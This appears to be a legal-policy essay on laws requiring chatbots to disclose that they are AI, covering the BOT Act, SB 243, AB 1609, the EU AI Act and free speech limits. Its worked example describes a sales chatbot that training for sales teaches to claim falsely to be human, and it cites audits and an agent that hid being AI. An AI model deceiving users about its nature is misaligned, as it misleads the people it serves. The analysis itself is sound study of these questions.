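| Keep up a human persona | Direct | 0% | *Love, Lies, and Language Models* |

An instruction to hide that a chatbot is an AI is strong evidence that whoever wrote it intended to mislead. Intent is harder to prove under the BOT Act when the instructions assign a role and don't mention disclosure, because a company can write an ordinary job description for its chatbot, and the chatbot may then claim to be human without being asked to. These results don't cover models released since June 2026.

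### A sales agent that learns to lie

Training can make such answers more common. Suppose the furniture shop builds its own version of Anna around another company's language model and rewards it for sales. The shop shows no notice, and its instructions don't mention Anna's identity. Whenever a customer buys a desk, training makes the replies that led up to the sale more likely.

Some customers ask whether Anna is a real person. At first it answers truthfully 99 times out of 100. Once in 100 times it replies, "Yes, and I have this desk at home." The truthful answer leads to a sale in 4% of these chats and the false one in 10%. If each round of training makes an answer more common in proportion to its sales, the odds of the false answer are multiplied by 10/4, or 2.5, every time:

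odds after *n* rounds = (1/99) × 2.5ⁿ

After five rounds about half the answers are false, and after ten about 99% are. Sales among the customers who ask rise from about 4% to almost 10%. Real training is less regular than this, and it could not reinforce the false answer if the model never gave it. But nobody has to write or approve the lie. A manager who sees only the sales figures will think Anna has become better at selling desks.

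### Whether anyone has broken the BOT Act

Both *RealityTest* and *Disclosure By Design* describe the BOT Act as requiring AI systems to disclose what they are. The shop could answer with an argument that has three premises:

1. Only a person can violate the Act.
2. That person must intend to mislead the customer about the bot's artificial identity.
3. Wanting higher sales is not the same as intending to mislead.

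If all three are true, nobody has violated the Act, even though Anna has told hundreds of customers that it is human and owns a desk. The remark about the desk is false on any reading of "content", so the case depends on the state of mind behind it.

**Only a person can violate the Act.** The Act's definition of a person, which AGORA reproduces, includes any "other legal entity", but software is not one. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American law, does not accept that a computer program can be an agent in the legal sense. That would count against a prosecutor who compared Anna to an employee whose lies can make an employer liable.

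The premise doesn't protect the shop from every claim, however. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness rather than intent. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But a prosecutor under the BOT Act must still prove the shop's intent.

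**The person must intend to mislead.** This premise has the firmest support in the text, because the Act forbids a person to use a bot "with the intent to mislead". The person using the bot must have that intent, so Anna's own intentions, if it had any, would not count.

A prosecutor could try to establish the shop's state of mind by combining what several employees know. The engineer knows that Anna learns from sales, and a clerk has read one complaint about Anna's claim to own a desk. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about reports of large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. But that case concerned knowledge, and it is much harder to establish an intent to mislead this way when no single employee had one.

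**A sales target is not an intent to mislead.** This is the weakest premise, because it depends on what the manager expected. American tort law often treats people as intending a result if they were substantially certain it would follow. If the engineer had warned the manager that Anna would almost certainly learn to claim to be human, and the manager had gone ahead to increase sales, it would be hard to separate the intent to sell from an intent to mislead. The BOT Act might still require more than near-certainty, because it also uses the words "for the purpose of" and "in order to".

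In the example, nobody gave such a warning. The published audits make false answers foreseeable, and a careful shop would have checked for them, but failing to check is only negligence. The statute requires intent and knowing deception, and even recklessness, which was enough for fraud in *Derry v Peek*, fits badly with that. All three premises therefore hold as long as the shop does not know about the false answers, and the BOT Act does not cover what Anna has done.

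### When the shop finds out

Suppose an employee reads 200 transcripts and reports that Anna tells customers it is human. From then on, whoever decides to keep Anna running does so knowing what it tells customers.

| What the manager does | Intent to mislead under the BOT Act |
|---|---|
| Corrects Anna the same day | No |
| Suspects a problem and orders staff to stop reading transcripts | Possible |
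| Schedules a correction for next month and leaves Anna running | Doubtful |
| Keeps Anna as it is because the answer sells desks | Yes |

The manager who stops the reviews may be wilfully blind. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact because it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A California court might reason the same way about the knowing deception that the BOT Act requires. The Act separately requires intent, and deliberate avoidance is some evidence of that too.

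The manager who waits a month knows that customers will be misled and accepts it. One test for intent is whether he would have waited just as long if the false answer had made no difference to sales. If an update in the middle of the month would have broken the checkout page, he probably would have waited anyway, and the delay does not show that he wanted to deceive customers. If he put off the correction until after the holiday sales, deceiving customers was part of his plan.

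The third premise fails for the manager who keeps Anna because the lie sells desks. He still wants higher sales, but he now uses the false answer to get them. The Act covers anyone who uses a bot with the required intent, even if the bot composed the message. He would be liable only for chats that took place after he decided to keep Anna for that reason. A shop that never reads its transcripts therefore has a better defence than one that reads them and hesitates, which gives companies a perverse incentive not to check.

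### What counts as deception

If an AI agent misleads hundreds of people, the definition of deception determines whether anyone has deceived them.

James Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. On this definition, Anna deceived customers only if software can have beliefs and intentions. If it cannot, the customers were mistaken but not deceived, at least until the manager found out.

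Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues keep this definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) but replace its mental terms with conditions on behaviour. Roughly, a system believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would act differently if it had observed that it was false. The test for whether a system intended an outcome is whether some other action would have served its goal just as well if the outcome had been guaranteed.

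For Anna, the outcome is the customer's belief that Anna is human. Suppose that instead of lying, Anna could change the subject to delivery times, which normally leads to a sale in 4% of chats. Suppose also that the customer would believe Anna was human either way. If changing the subject would then sell as many desks as the lie, the false belief was the reason for the lie. If the lie would still sell more, perhaps because customers like hearing that someone owns the desk, the false belief was not the whole reason.

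This makes machine intent testable, for example by checking whether Anna claims to be human more often to customers who seem doubtful. The test would require many chats under controlled conditions. GPT-4's note that it should not reveal itself suggests intent but does not prove it, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what determines its answer. Even a test that found intent would not change the result in California, because it would establish the bot's intent rather than a person's.

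*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples by Peter Park and colleagues, defines deception without requiring intent, as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Anna meets this definition because its false answers form a pattern, and the pattern exists because those answers sell desks. A critic could object that this stretches the word "deception" by treating the shop's sales agent like a con artist even if nobody is to blame. The definition works well for deciding whether a product needs fixing, but much less well for deciding whether someone deserves punishment.

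| What happened | Traditional account | Ward and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna learned to claim to be human because customers who believe it buy more | Only if software can intend | Deception, if Anna passes the tests | Deception |
| Anna made the claim once at random, and a customer believed it | No deception | No deception | No deception |
| Anna made the claim, but the customer didn't believe it | No deception | No deception | No deception |

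The last row is where both laws depart from all three definitions, because neither requires the customer to have believed anything.

### A duty that applies to the design

The shop is the provider under the AI Act because it built Anna and put the agent into service under its own name. The shop breached Article 50(1) in the first chat, before Anna had learned to claim to be human, because it had not designed Anna to tell people that they were talking to an AI.

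Suppose the shop puts a banner above the chat but leaves the training unchanged. After ten rounds of training, Anna contradicts the banner by claiming to be human nearly every time someone asks. In California, the banner would give the shop a good argument for the disclosure defence, since the shop never scripted the denial. Under Article 50(1), the choice of what to reward is part of how the shop "designed and developed" Anna, and that design produced a chatbot that contradicts the notice. The shop could object that an honest notice and an unforeseen denial should not amount to a breach. That is a reason for a lower fine, but the duty has no exception for denials the shop didn't foresee.

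The European Commission holds providers responsible throughout a system's lifecycle, so the duty also covers what Anna learns after launch. If a vendor sells Anna with a feature that keeps training it on each shop's sales, that feature is part of the vendor's product, and the vendor would find it hard to blame the shops for what Anna learned.

The audits suggest how a provider could comply. In a second test of the neurosurgeon role, Diep found that 22.7% of answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI under the original instructions. The share rose to 66.6% when the instructions also told the model to be honest if someone asked about its true nature. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised the share only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was role-playing lowered it to 12.4%. In *Disclosure By Design*, an instruction to disclose the AI when asked had little effect when paired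 with a second instruction to hide it, and disclosure stayed below 25%. Adding a disclosure instruction helps, but if the shop also rewards Anna for sales, it is training her to disregard that instruction.

It would be safer for a separate program, rather than Anna, to answer questions about identity. The program could detect them and send a fixed, truthful reply that training cannot change. *Disclosure By Design* proposes such filters but warns that attackers can get around them. The shop would also have to test the filter with many phrasings after each update. The underlying model's maker could train it to disclose reliably. However, Article 50(1) applies to systems rather than models, so the European Commission only encourages model makers to take such measures.

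### Agents that might meet a person

*Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a note by the law firm William Fry, calls the guidelines' approach to AI agents a "decisively agentic reading" of Article 50(1). Under point 31, agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. A TaskRabbit worker in Europe should therefore learn that an AI agent is hiring him for a research group, but the name "Mary Brown" conceals both facts. The exclusion for systems that serve only scientific research might still exempt a researcher, but it would not exempt a company using the same agent to hire workers.

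An agent should also identify itself to the person who gives it instructions, at steps such as authorising a payment or reporting a result. This includes cases where it relies on another AI system's output. The European Commission suggests that agents could carry verifiable credentials, for instance in the EU's digital identity wallets. A credential would help a business check whom an agent represents, but would be less useful to a worker reading a chat message, who needs a plain statement that the sender is an AI.

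The most disputed point is which agents the duty covers. Article 50(1) applies to systems "intended to interact directly" with people, but the guidelines cover agents that are "capable of interacting" with them. In Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, two lawyers at Stibbe argue that this wording goes beyond the literal text. They add that the guidelines extend the duty to indirect contact, because an agent that deals only with other agents may be part of a chain that ends with a person.

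The Act's wording supports the criticism. Almost any agent with an email account can write to a stranger, even if its provider designed it only to sort invoices. Elsewhere, the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider whose documents exclude contact with outsiders could say that it never intended such contact.

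The Act's wording makes less difference for most agents on the market. An agent sold to make bookings or negotiate prices is clearly intended to deal with people, and so was the GPT-4 agent once its instructions told it to hire a human. The hard case is an agent that contacts someone on its own initiative during a task that involves no people, such as a coding agent that emails a stranger for a password. The guidelines would cover it if contact with people was reasonably likely, which is a narrower test than whether the agent was capable of such contact. A court that followed the Act's text strictly would exclude such agents, even though theirs is the behaviour providers least expect.

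### The developers' own rules

AI companies have also written their own identity rules. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, a business that builds on Claude may give it another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI when someone asks "directly and sincerely". The constitution's honesty rules cover sincere statements, so Claude is not lying when it plays a human character in a role-play that the user has set up.

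The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely on a general rule against misleading the user, whether by false statements or by deliberately withholding information. A user can waive this rule, for instance by asking for wrong answers, but the business that builds on the model cannot. The shop therefore could not order Anna to claim to be human, but a customer who wanted to act out a scene with a human salesperson could. A rule that protects users still has to be extended to people like the TaskRabbit worker, who receives messages from an agent working for someone else.

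These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models often fall short. In *RealityTest*, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released after publishing the constitution, disclosed that it was an AI in 66% of its answers when it had a role. The rate fell below 5% when its instructions also told it never to say it was AI. Some of the answers that did not disclose this were evasive rather than false, and so did not break a rule against denial.

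Anthropic's test of sincerity depends on the user's state of mind, which neither law uses. Suppose two people ask the same companion chatbot, "Are you human?" One is playing a detective who suspects that a character is an android, and the other has begun to wonder whether a real woman is writing to him. Answering "yes" could be fair to the first and cruel to the second, and the model has to infer which one it is talking to.

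*Disclosure By Design* avoids the guess by considering only the wording of the question. "Are you a human?" always gets a truthful answer, while "Are you my girlfriend?" does not count as a question about AI identity. This would occasionally interrupt a detective story, but that seems less serious than misjudging someone who is confused. The guidelines are similarly strict and call for disclosure whenever someone asks about the system's nature.

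Rules that require disclosure only in response to a direct question leave a larger gap. In *RealityTest*, only 31% of people's responses asked directly whether they were dealing with an AI, although the researchers had told them to find out. People asked even less often in the dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match, and more of them tried something like "Can we video call?" Someone who sends that message may want the truth just as sincerely, but a model that discloses only when asked directly could decline the call and never mention that it is an AI.

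## California's later bills on chatbots and the free speech objection

In early 2025, a companion chatbot could tell a Californian user that it was human without breaking the BOT Act, as long as nobody was using it to sell something or win a vote. On 1 January 2026, the state added a test for such chatbots based on what a reasonable person would believe, and left the BOT Act's intent test in place.

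### SB 243 and companion chatbots

The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025. The bill defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human traits and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Its duties apply to the operator, meaning whoever makes the platform available to a user in California.

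If a reasonable person would be misled into believing they were interacting with a human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. This duty applies even if nobody intended the confusion and the chatbot isn't selling anything. Someone like Bue who lived in Sacramento could therefore rely on this law where the BOT Act would not help him, though Meta would point to the labels it already displayed.

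The definition excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss topics such as mental health or self-harm. It also excludes stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A third exclusion covers bots used "only for customer service", a business's operations, productivity and similar tasks, so SB 243 does not apply to the furniture shop's Anna, however human she seems. The word "only" may leave some general-purpose assistants within the law, because many people who use them for work also use them for company.

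SB 243 gives operators further duties towards users they know to be minors. They must always tell these users that they are interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled. By default, they must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. The law does not require the three-hourly reminder for adults, or expressly require a chatbot to answer truthfully when an adult asks whether it is human.

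Unlike the BOT Act, SB 243 lets people sue directly. A user who has suffered "injury in fact" can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The user does not have to have lost money or property, which the UCL requires of private plaintiffs. SB 243 does not specify how to count violations, so a user who had 200 conversations without a notice might claim $1,000 or $200,000.

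### A duty that begins with confusion

Article 50(1) requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious, while SB 243 requires that adults be notified only if a reasonable person would be misled. The result is the same for a chatbot that everyone recognises as an AI and for one that fools everyone, but it differs for a chatbot that leaves people unsure.

A hypothetical app matches lonely people with pen friends, some of whom are volunteers and others AI. A help page explains this, but individual letters carry no label. One AI pen friend, Robin, has a drawn portrait and writes warmly about books and the user's family. When the company surveys 200 of Robin's correspondents, 50 think Robin is a volunteer, 40 recognise that Robin is an AI, and 110 cannot tell.

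Under SB 243, the company probably doesn't have to add a notice, because the test is whether a reasonable person "would be misled", and the typical correspondent is undecided. A plaintiff could still argue that 50 mistaken people are enough. The company would have to add a notice in the EU, because only a fifth of the correspondents know what Robin is, far from the "almost no doubt" that the European Commission expects.

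Robin's letters could change the result under California law. If Robin writes that a hospital shift delayed this week's letter, most reasonable readers will conclude that a person wrote it.

The laws also differ in who loses when nobody has surveyed users. In California, the plaintiff has to show that people would be misled, so a company may prefer not to learn what its users believe. A European provider that wants to leave out the notice needs that evidence, because it has to show that the AI is obvious.

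### The three versions of AB 410

AB 410 would have applied to many kinds of bots, not just companions. Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced it on 4 February 2025 and amended it twice. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB410* (2025) compares the bill's texts and includes the original wording that the March amendment deleted.

| | 4 February | 24 March | 3 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to mislead | Deleted | Kept in the old prohibition, but irrelevant to the new duties | Same as March |
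| First contact | Using a bot is unlawful without disclosure | Disclose before any interaction | Disclose when the bot first communicates |
| Questions about identity | Disclose if asked or prompted | Answer truthfully | Answer truthfully |
| Attempts to mislead about identity | No separate rule | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Who has the new duties | The person using the bot | The bot itself | The person using the bot to communicate autonomously |
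| Penalty | None added | None added | $1,000 per violation |

Only the first version would have abolished the intent test. The later versions kept the 2018 prohibition and added duties that applied regardless of intent, so a prosecutor would rarely have needed the old rule. The April version let the Attorney General and local prosecutors seek the penalty or a court order to stop the violation, but gave individuals no right to sue.

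The April amendment also changed the definition of a bot. Generative AI had to produce substantially all of the bot's output, and a reasonable person had to be able to believe that the bot was human. The bill would have weakened the old prohibition in one respect, because the new definition applied to it too. Someone who programmed hundreds of accounts to post prewritten lies for a candidate would no longer have been using "bots", even if they clearly intended to deceive.

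Another flaw was that the bill put the duty to answer truthfully in a section that still shielded a person who disclosed the bot from liability "under this section". A company whose chatbot carried a notice but claimed to be human could have argued that the notice excused the lie. A court would probably have rejected this argument, because accepting it would have left the duty to answer with almost no effect.

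The bill's sponsor, the National Youth AI Council, criticized the BOT Act's "outdated intent-based standard" for ignoring deception outside sales and elections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This criticism combines two separate limits of the Act, its intent requirement and its restriction to sales and elections. A chatbot that poses as a therapist to keep someone talking may be intended to deceive, and it falls outside the Act only because its purpose is neither commercial nor electoral. The California State Association of Psychiatrists supported the bill because it feared such chatbots could spread misinformation and keep people from real care.

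Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group, opposed the bill and defended the 2018 law's focus on deception for money or votes. It argued that people rely on anonymity online to avoid being harassed or losing their jobs, and that whistleblowers might one day use bots to publish what they know. It also described a harmless bot, built by one of its members, that alerted Twitter users when surveillance technology appeared on the agenda of a Bay Area council. That example is weak support for the group's case, because nobody had tried to hide that the account was a bot and a label would not have hindered it.

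The April amendments addressed some of the objections. Oakland Privacy had complained that the wording seemed to treat bots as legal persons, and the new text put the duties on whoever used the bot. The amendments also excluded cartoon characters and other obviously artificial speakers. By July, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed Microsoft as a supporter and knew of no opponents.

The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 13 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). Senate Appropriations Committee staff then warned of unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts, and put an eight-hour court day at about $10,500. The committee held the bill on 29 August 2025. The record includes no reason, so it is unclear whether the cost was decisive.

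### What the Legislature passed in 2026

California lawmakers returned to chatbots like the furniture shop's the following year. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces a customer service law that the governor signed on 28 September 2026. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for a Californian law that doesn't specify one.

AB 1609 prohibits a business from representing that a customer service chatbot is human. It also requires the business to disclose the AI if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled" into believing the chatbot is human. Neither rule mentions intent. The first rule also has no disclosure defence, so a banner above the chat identifying the AI would not excuse a chatbot scripted to say it is an employee.

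The law could also cover a claim that the chatbot invents, as Anna did after learning from her sales. The business would argue that it did not make the claim itself. But the chatbot speaks to customers on its behalf, and a similar argument failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The business might instead cite AB 1609's exception for circumstances that it could neither foresee nor control, though published audits in which chatbots claim to be human make it harder to argue that the claim was unforeseeable.

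AB 1609 covers much of the telephone use that the BOT Act leaves out. It applies even if the chatbot is not "online", and it requires the notice to be in the same medium as the conversation. A large retailer's voice agent would have to identify itself aloud if callers were likely to take it for a person. But a Duplex-style agent that calls a salon for a customer is outside the law, because it does not provide the salon's customer service.

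The law's main limit is that it applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that an earlier draft covered any operator of a customer service chatbot available in California. The Legislature then narrowed the disclosure rules to the large companies that also have to connect customers with a human.

That second duty attracted most of the attention. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) opens by stating that generative AI chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". Labour unions supported the bill, arguing that chatbots waste customers' time and replace workers. InternetWorks, an industry group, objected that the rules on waiting times and human support treated very different services alike. The Assembly gave final approval by 58 votes to 18.

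A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000. If a court counted each of 10,000 undisclosed chats as a violation, the maximum would be $99,995,000, about four times the UCL figure for the same chats. Only public prosecutors can seek these penalties. AB 1609 creates no private right to sue, but it doesn't expressly say that customers who have lost money can't base a UCL claim on a violation.

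Another 2026 law, the companion chatbot law that the governor signed on 10 September, does rule out private UCL claims (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It keeps SB 243's reasonable-person notice for everyone and replaces the rules for minors. Operators that admit children must tell them, in language suited to a child, that they are dealing with AI, and must repeat this during long conversations. Operators must also take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human".

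This rule covers false claims about feelings, which the BOT Act and Article 50(1) do little to restrict. It may also help some adults, because an operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. Intent affects the penalty, which is up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

The dates in SB 1119 appear to leave a six-month gap in the disclosure rules specific to children. The new children's rules start on 1 July 2027, but the amendment that deletes SB 243's rules for known minors has no delayed start date and should take effect on 1 January 2027. Until July, the reasonable-person notice would be the only one of these disclosure rules protecting children.

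CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) and LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) show that two other companion chatbot bills went to the inactive file on 30 August. Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's summary of the session, reports that the governor signed SB 1050, which requires advertisers to disclose any realistic AI-generated performer featured prominently in an advertisement. This could matter if the furniture shop puts an AI-generated "Anna" in a commercial, but it does not apply to her chats with customers.

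As of late 2026, the result depends on the kind of bot.

| Bot | Specific California rule | Does it require intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Small shop's sales chatbot | BOT Act | Yes |
| Large retailer's service chatbot | BOT Act, joined by AB 1609 in January 2027 | Not under AB 1609 |
| Companion chatbot for adults | SB 243 | No |
| Companion chatbot for children | SB 243, then SB 1119's new rules from July 2027 | No |
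| Political bot on a social network | BOT Act | Yes |

### Maine, Utah and Colorado

Other states have chosen different triggers for disclosure. Maine's 2025 law requires anyone who uses a chatbot in trade and commerce to disclose it clearly and conspicuously if the use "may mislead" a reasonable consumer into thinking the chatbot is human. The law took effect that September, and a breach counts as an unfair trade practice.

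Utah's law has applied since May 2024. As amended in 2025, it requires a business to disclose generative AI when a consumer clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are dealing with a human. Asking "Can we video call?" is probably not clear enough. In certain high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical advice, members of regulated occupations must disclose it without being asked.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closest to the European rule. It required disclosure to every consumer who interacted with an AI system, unless a reasonable person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. In 2025, the legislature postponed the start of this requirement to 30 June 2026. The 2024 wording is therefore better evidence of how a state might copy Europe than of Colorado's current law.

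Robin's survey shows how much a few words can matter. The table assumes that each rule covered the pen-friend app.

| Rule | When disclosure is necessary | Result for Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | The user clearly asks | Only for those who ask |
| SB 243 | A reasonable person would be misled | Probably no notice |
| AB 1609 | A reasonable person is likely to be misled | Arguable |
| Maine | A reasonable consumer may be misled | Probably a notice |
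| Colorado, 2024 text | Always, unless the AI is obvious | Notice |

A case under AB 1609 is arguable because a quarter of Robin's correspondents may be more than the few careless consumers whom courts disregard under *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble*. The final wording is easier for a prosecutor to satisfy than "would be misled", which was still in the text the Senate Judiciary Committee was analysing in June 2026.

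### Compelled speech

California might have avoided these differences by requiring every bot to identify itself, but such a law would raise constitutional problems. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. The information was true, but the Court held that forcing speakers to include it altered their message.

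A bot that must open with "I am a bot" also has to deliver a message its user did not choose. When such a duty applies to fully protected speech, the state normally has to show that the duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. However, the Court added in a footnote to *Riley* that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A bot label resembles that disclosure because both identify the kind of speaker.

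States have more freedom to require disclosures in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe costs. The Court allowed the state to require that lawyers disclose this. It reasoned that a business has little interest in withholding purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services, so a disclosure requirement need only be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

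A notice that Anna is automated fits this rule well because it is factual, takes one sentence and concerns a service the shop provides. AB 1609 is therefore fairly safe from a free speech challenge, even without an intent test. However, the Court limited *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), where it ruled against notices that California had imposed on pregnancy centres. One problem was that California had shown only a hypothetical need for one of the notices. The Court decided the case five days after the June 2018 amendment narrowed the BOT Act.

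Evidence about what people believe could therefore help decide whether a labelling law is constitutional. A challenger could cite the British experiment, in which nearly everyone recognised an unlabelled chatbot, and the state could respond with the recordings of cloned voices, which listeners often mistook for real ones. SB 243 and AB 1609 are easier to defend than a universal label because they require a notice only where confusion is likely.

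### What an intent requirement protects

False speech doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The justices in the majority distinguished his lie from fraud, in which someone lies to obtain money or another benefit. Because the BOT Act requires intent and purpose, the conduct it prohibits is close to fraud.

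*Alvarez* also gives courts a reason to read "content" narrowly. When a statute has two plausible meanings, courts often choose the one that avoids a constitutional question. Banning a campaign bot that uses a human name but offers only sincere opinions raises a serious constitutional question, whereas a ban on knowingly lying about desks to sell them raises hardly any.

EFF's objections in 2018 concerned more than fraud. It also wanted to protect satire, including jokes about people who can't resist arguing even with a bot. In 2016 the programmer Sarah Nyberg ran a Twitter account called Arguetron that posted provocative political opinions and automatically answered anyone who objected. Some people argued with it for hours. A prominent label would have spoiled the joke for much of its audience.

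An intent requirement alone would not protect such a bot, because a satirist who wants people to argue with software may well intend to mislead them about what it is. The March 2018 version of the BOT Act required intent and could still have covered the bot. The final Act protects it by requiring that the deception be aimed at a sale or a vote. For art and satire, the free speech case for limiting the law to certain purposes is therefore stronger than the case for requiring intent.

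The intent requirement matters more for people who speak about elections. A volunteer who sets up a bot to answer questions about a ballot measure and forgets to label it is engaging in political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. Under the BOT Act, she is not liable for her carelessness. The Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on certain election broadcasts in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) without requiring an intent to deceive, so a legislature could argue that she doesn't need the intent requirement. But those disclaimers applied to paid broadcasts by organisations, which can more easily be expected to know the rules than a volunteer can.

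### Anonymous speakers

In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A bot label discloses less than a signature, because it doesn't identify the person behind the account. But Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo warn in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that enforcement can expose anonymous speakers. If an official suspects that an unlabelled account is a bot, a human author may have to come forward to prove otherwise.

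This is a serious objection to a rule for all social media accounts. A dissident who writes in stiff, repetitive English could be suspected of being a bot, and she might have to give up her anonymity to show that she isn't. Requiring intent gives her some protection, because an official would have to prove more than a missing label. But the requirement could also make an investigation more intrusive, since private messages are the best evidence of what someone intended.

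Lamo and Calo also fear that rules for identifying bots would give platforms and other governments a ready-made system for censorship. That criticism applies to the duties that the original SB 1001 placed on platforms. It applies little to SB 243, because operators of companion chatbots already know that their chatbots are AI and need not investigate any human speaker.

Their third objection is that disclosure laws fit poorly with legislators' stated aims. The British experiment supports this objection if the aim is to reduce persuasion, since a label did not make the chatbot less persuasive. The objection is less convincing if the aim is simply to let people know what they are talking to, because a label does that whether or not it changes anyone's opinion.

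### Whether a chatbot's output is someone's speech

EFF repeated its objection in a 2025 letter about AB 410. It argued that a disclosure rule not limited to malicious or deceptive chatbots served no significant interest, and that humans had written the answers of simple chatbots and the code of sophisticated ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that EFF's point applied better to older bots. A program with scripted answers delivers its author's message, but the people who train a generative model do not choose each sentence.

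The committee relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). She suggested that technology could weaken the link between an AI system's output and a human's right to speak. That was one justice's view, and the case was about social media moderation, not chatbots. The committee also quoted Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who wrote that AI programs have no self to express. But they lean towards protecting AI output, mainly because of the rights of people who use it to speak or who want to hear it.

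Listeners' rights don't clearly favour the objectors. A label leaves everything else the chatbot produces unchanged and gives listeners a fact that many of them want. The main exception is a user who doesn't want an immersive story interrupted. An operator can usually meet that concern by putting the notice outside the story.

The committee's argument also makes the intent test harder to defend. The less a person controls what a chatbot writes, the weaker their claim that a label interferes with their speech, but the harder it is to prove that they intended a false statement. An intent-based law therefore works worst for autonomous chatbots, where the free speech reason for having one is weakest.

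The committee had weaker support for its claim that courts "routinely" uphold disclosure requirements under a less demanding test. It took this from *Citizens United v. Schneiderman* (2018), in which a federal appeals court allowed New York to collect the names of charities' donors. That rule required a confidential report to officials rather than a message to an audience. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's similar rule because the state had not tailored it narrowly enough.

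### No direct ruling yet

No court appears to have decided whether the BOT Act, SB 243 or another state's chatbot disclosure law violates the First Amendment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a companion chatbot's output was speech. The case did not concern a disclosure requirement, and another court could disagree.

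*Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), about a California law on deceptive AI-made election material, is a closer comparison. Christopher Kohls made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. The law allowed parody only with a label at least as large as the largest text in the video, and in his case the label would have filled the screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law but kept its requirement that audio-only recordings include a spoken disclosure.
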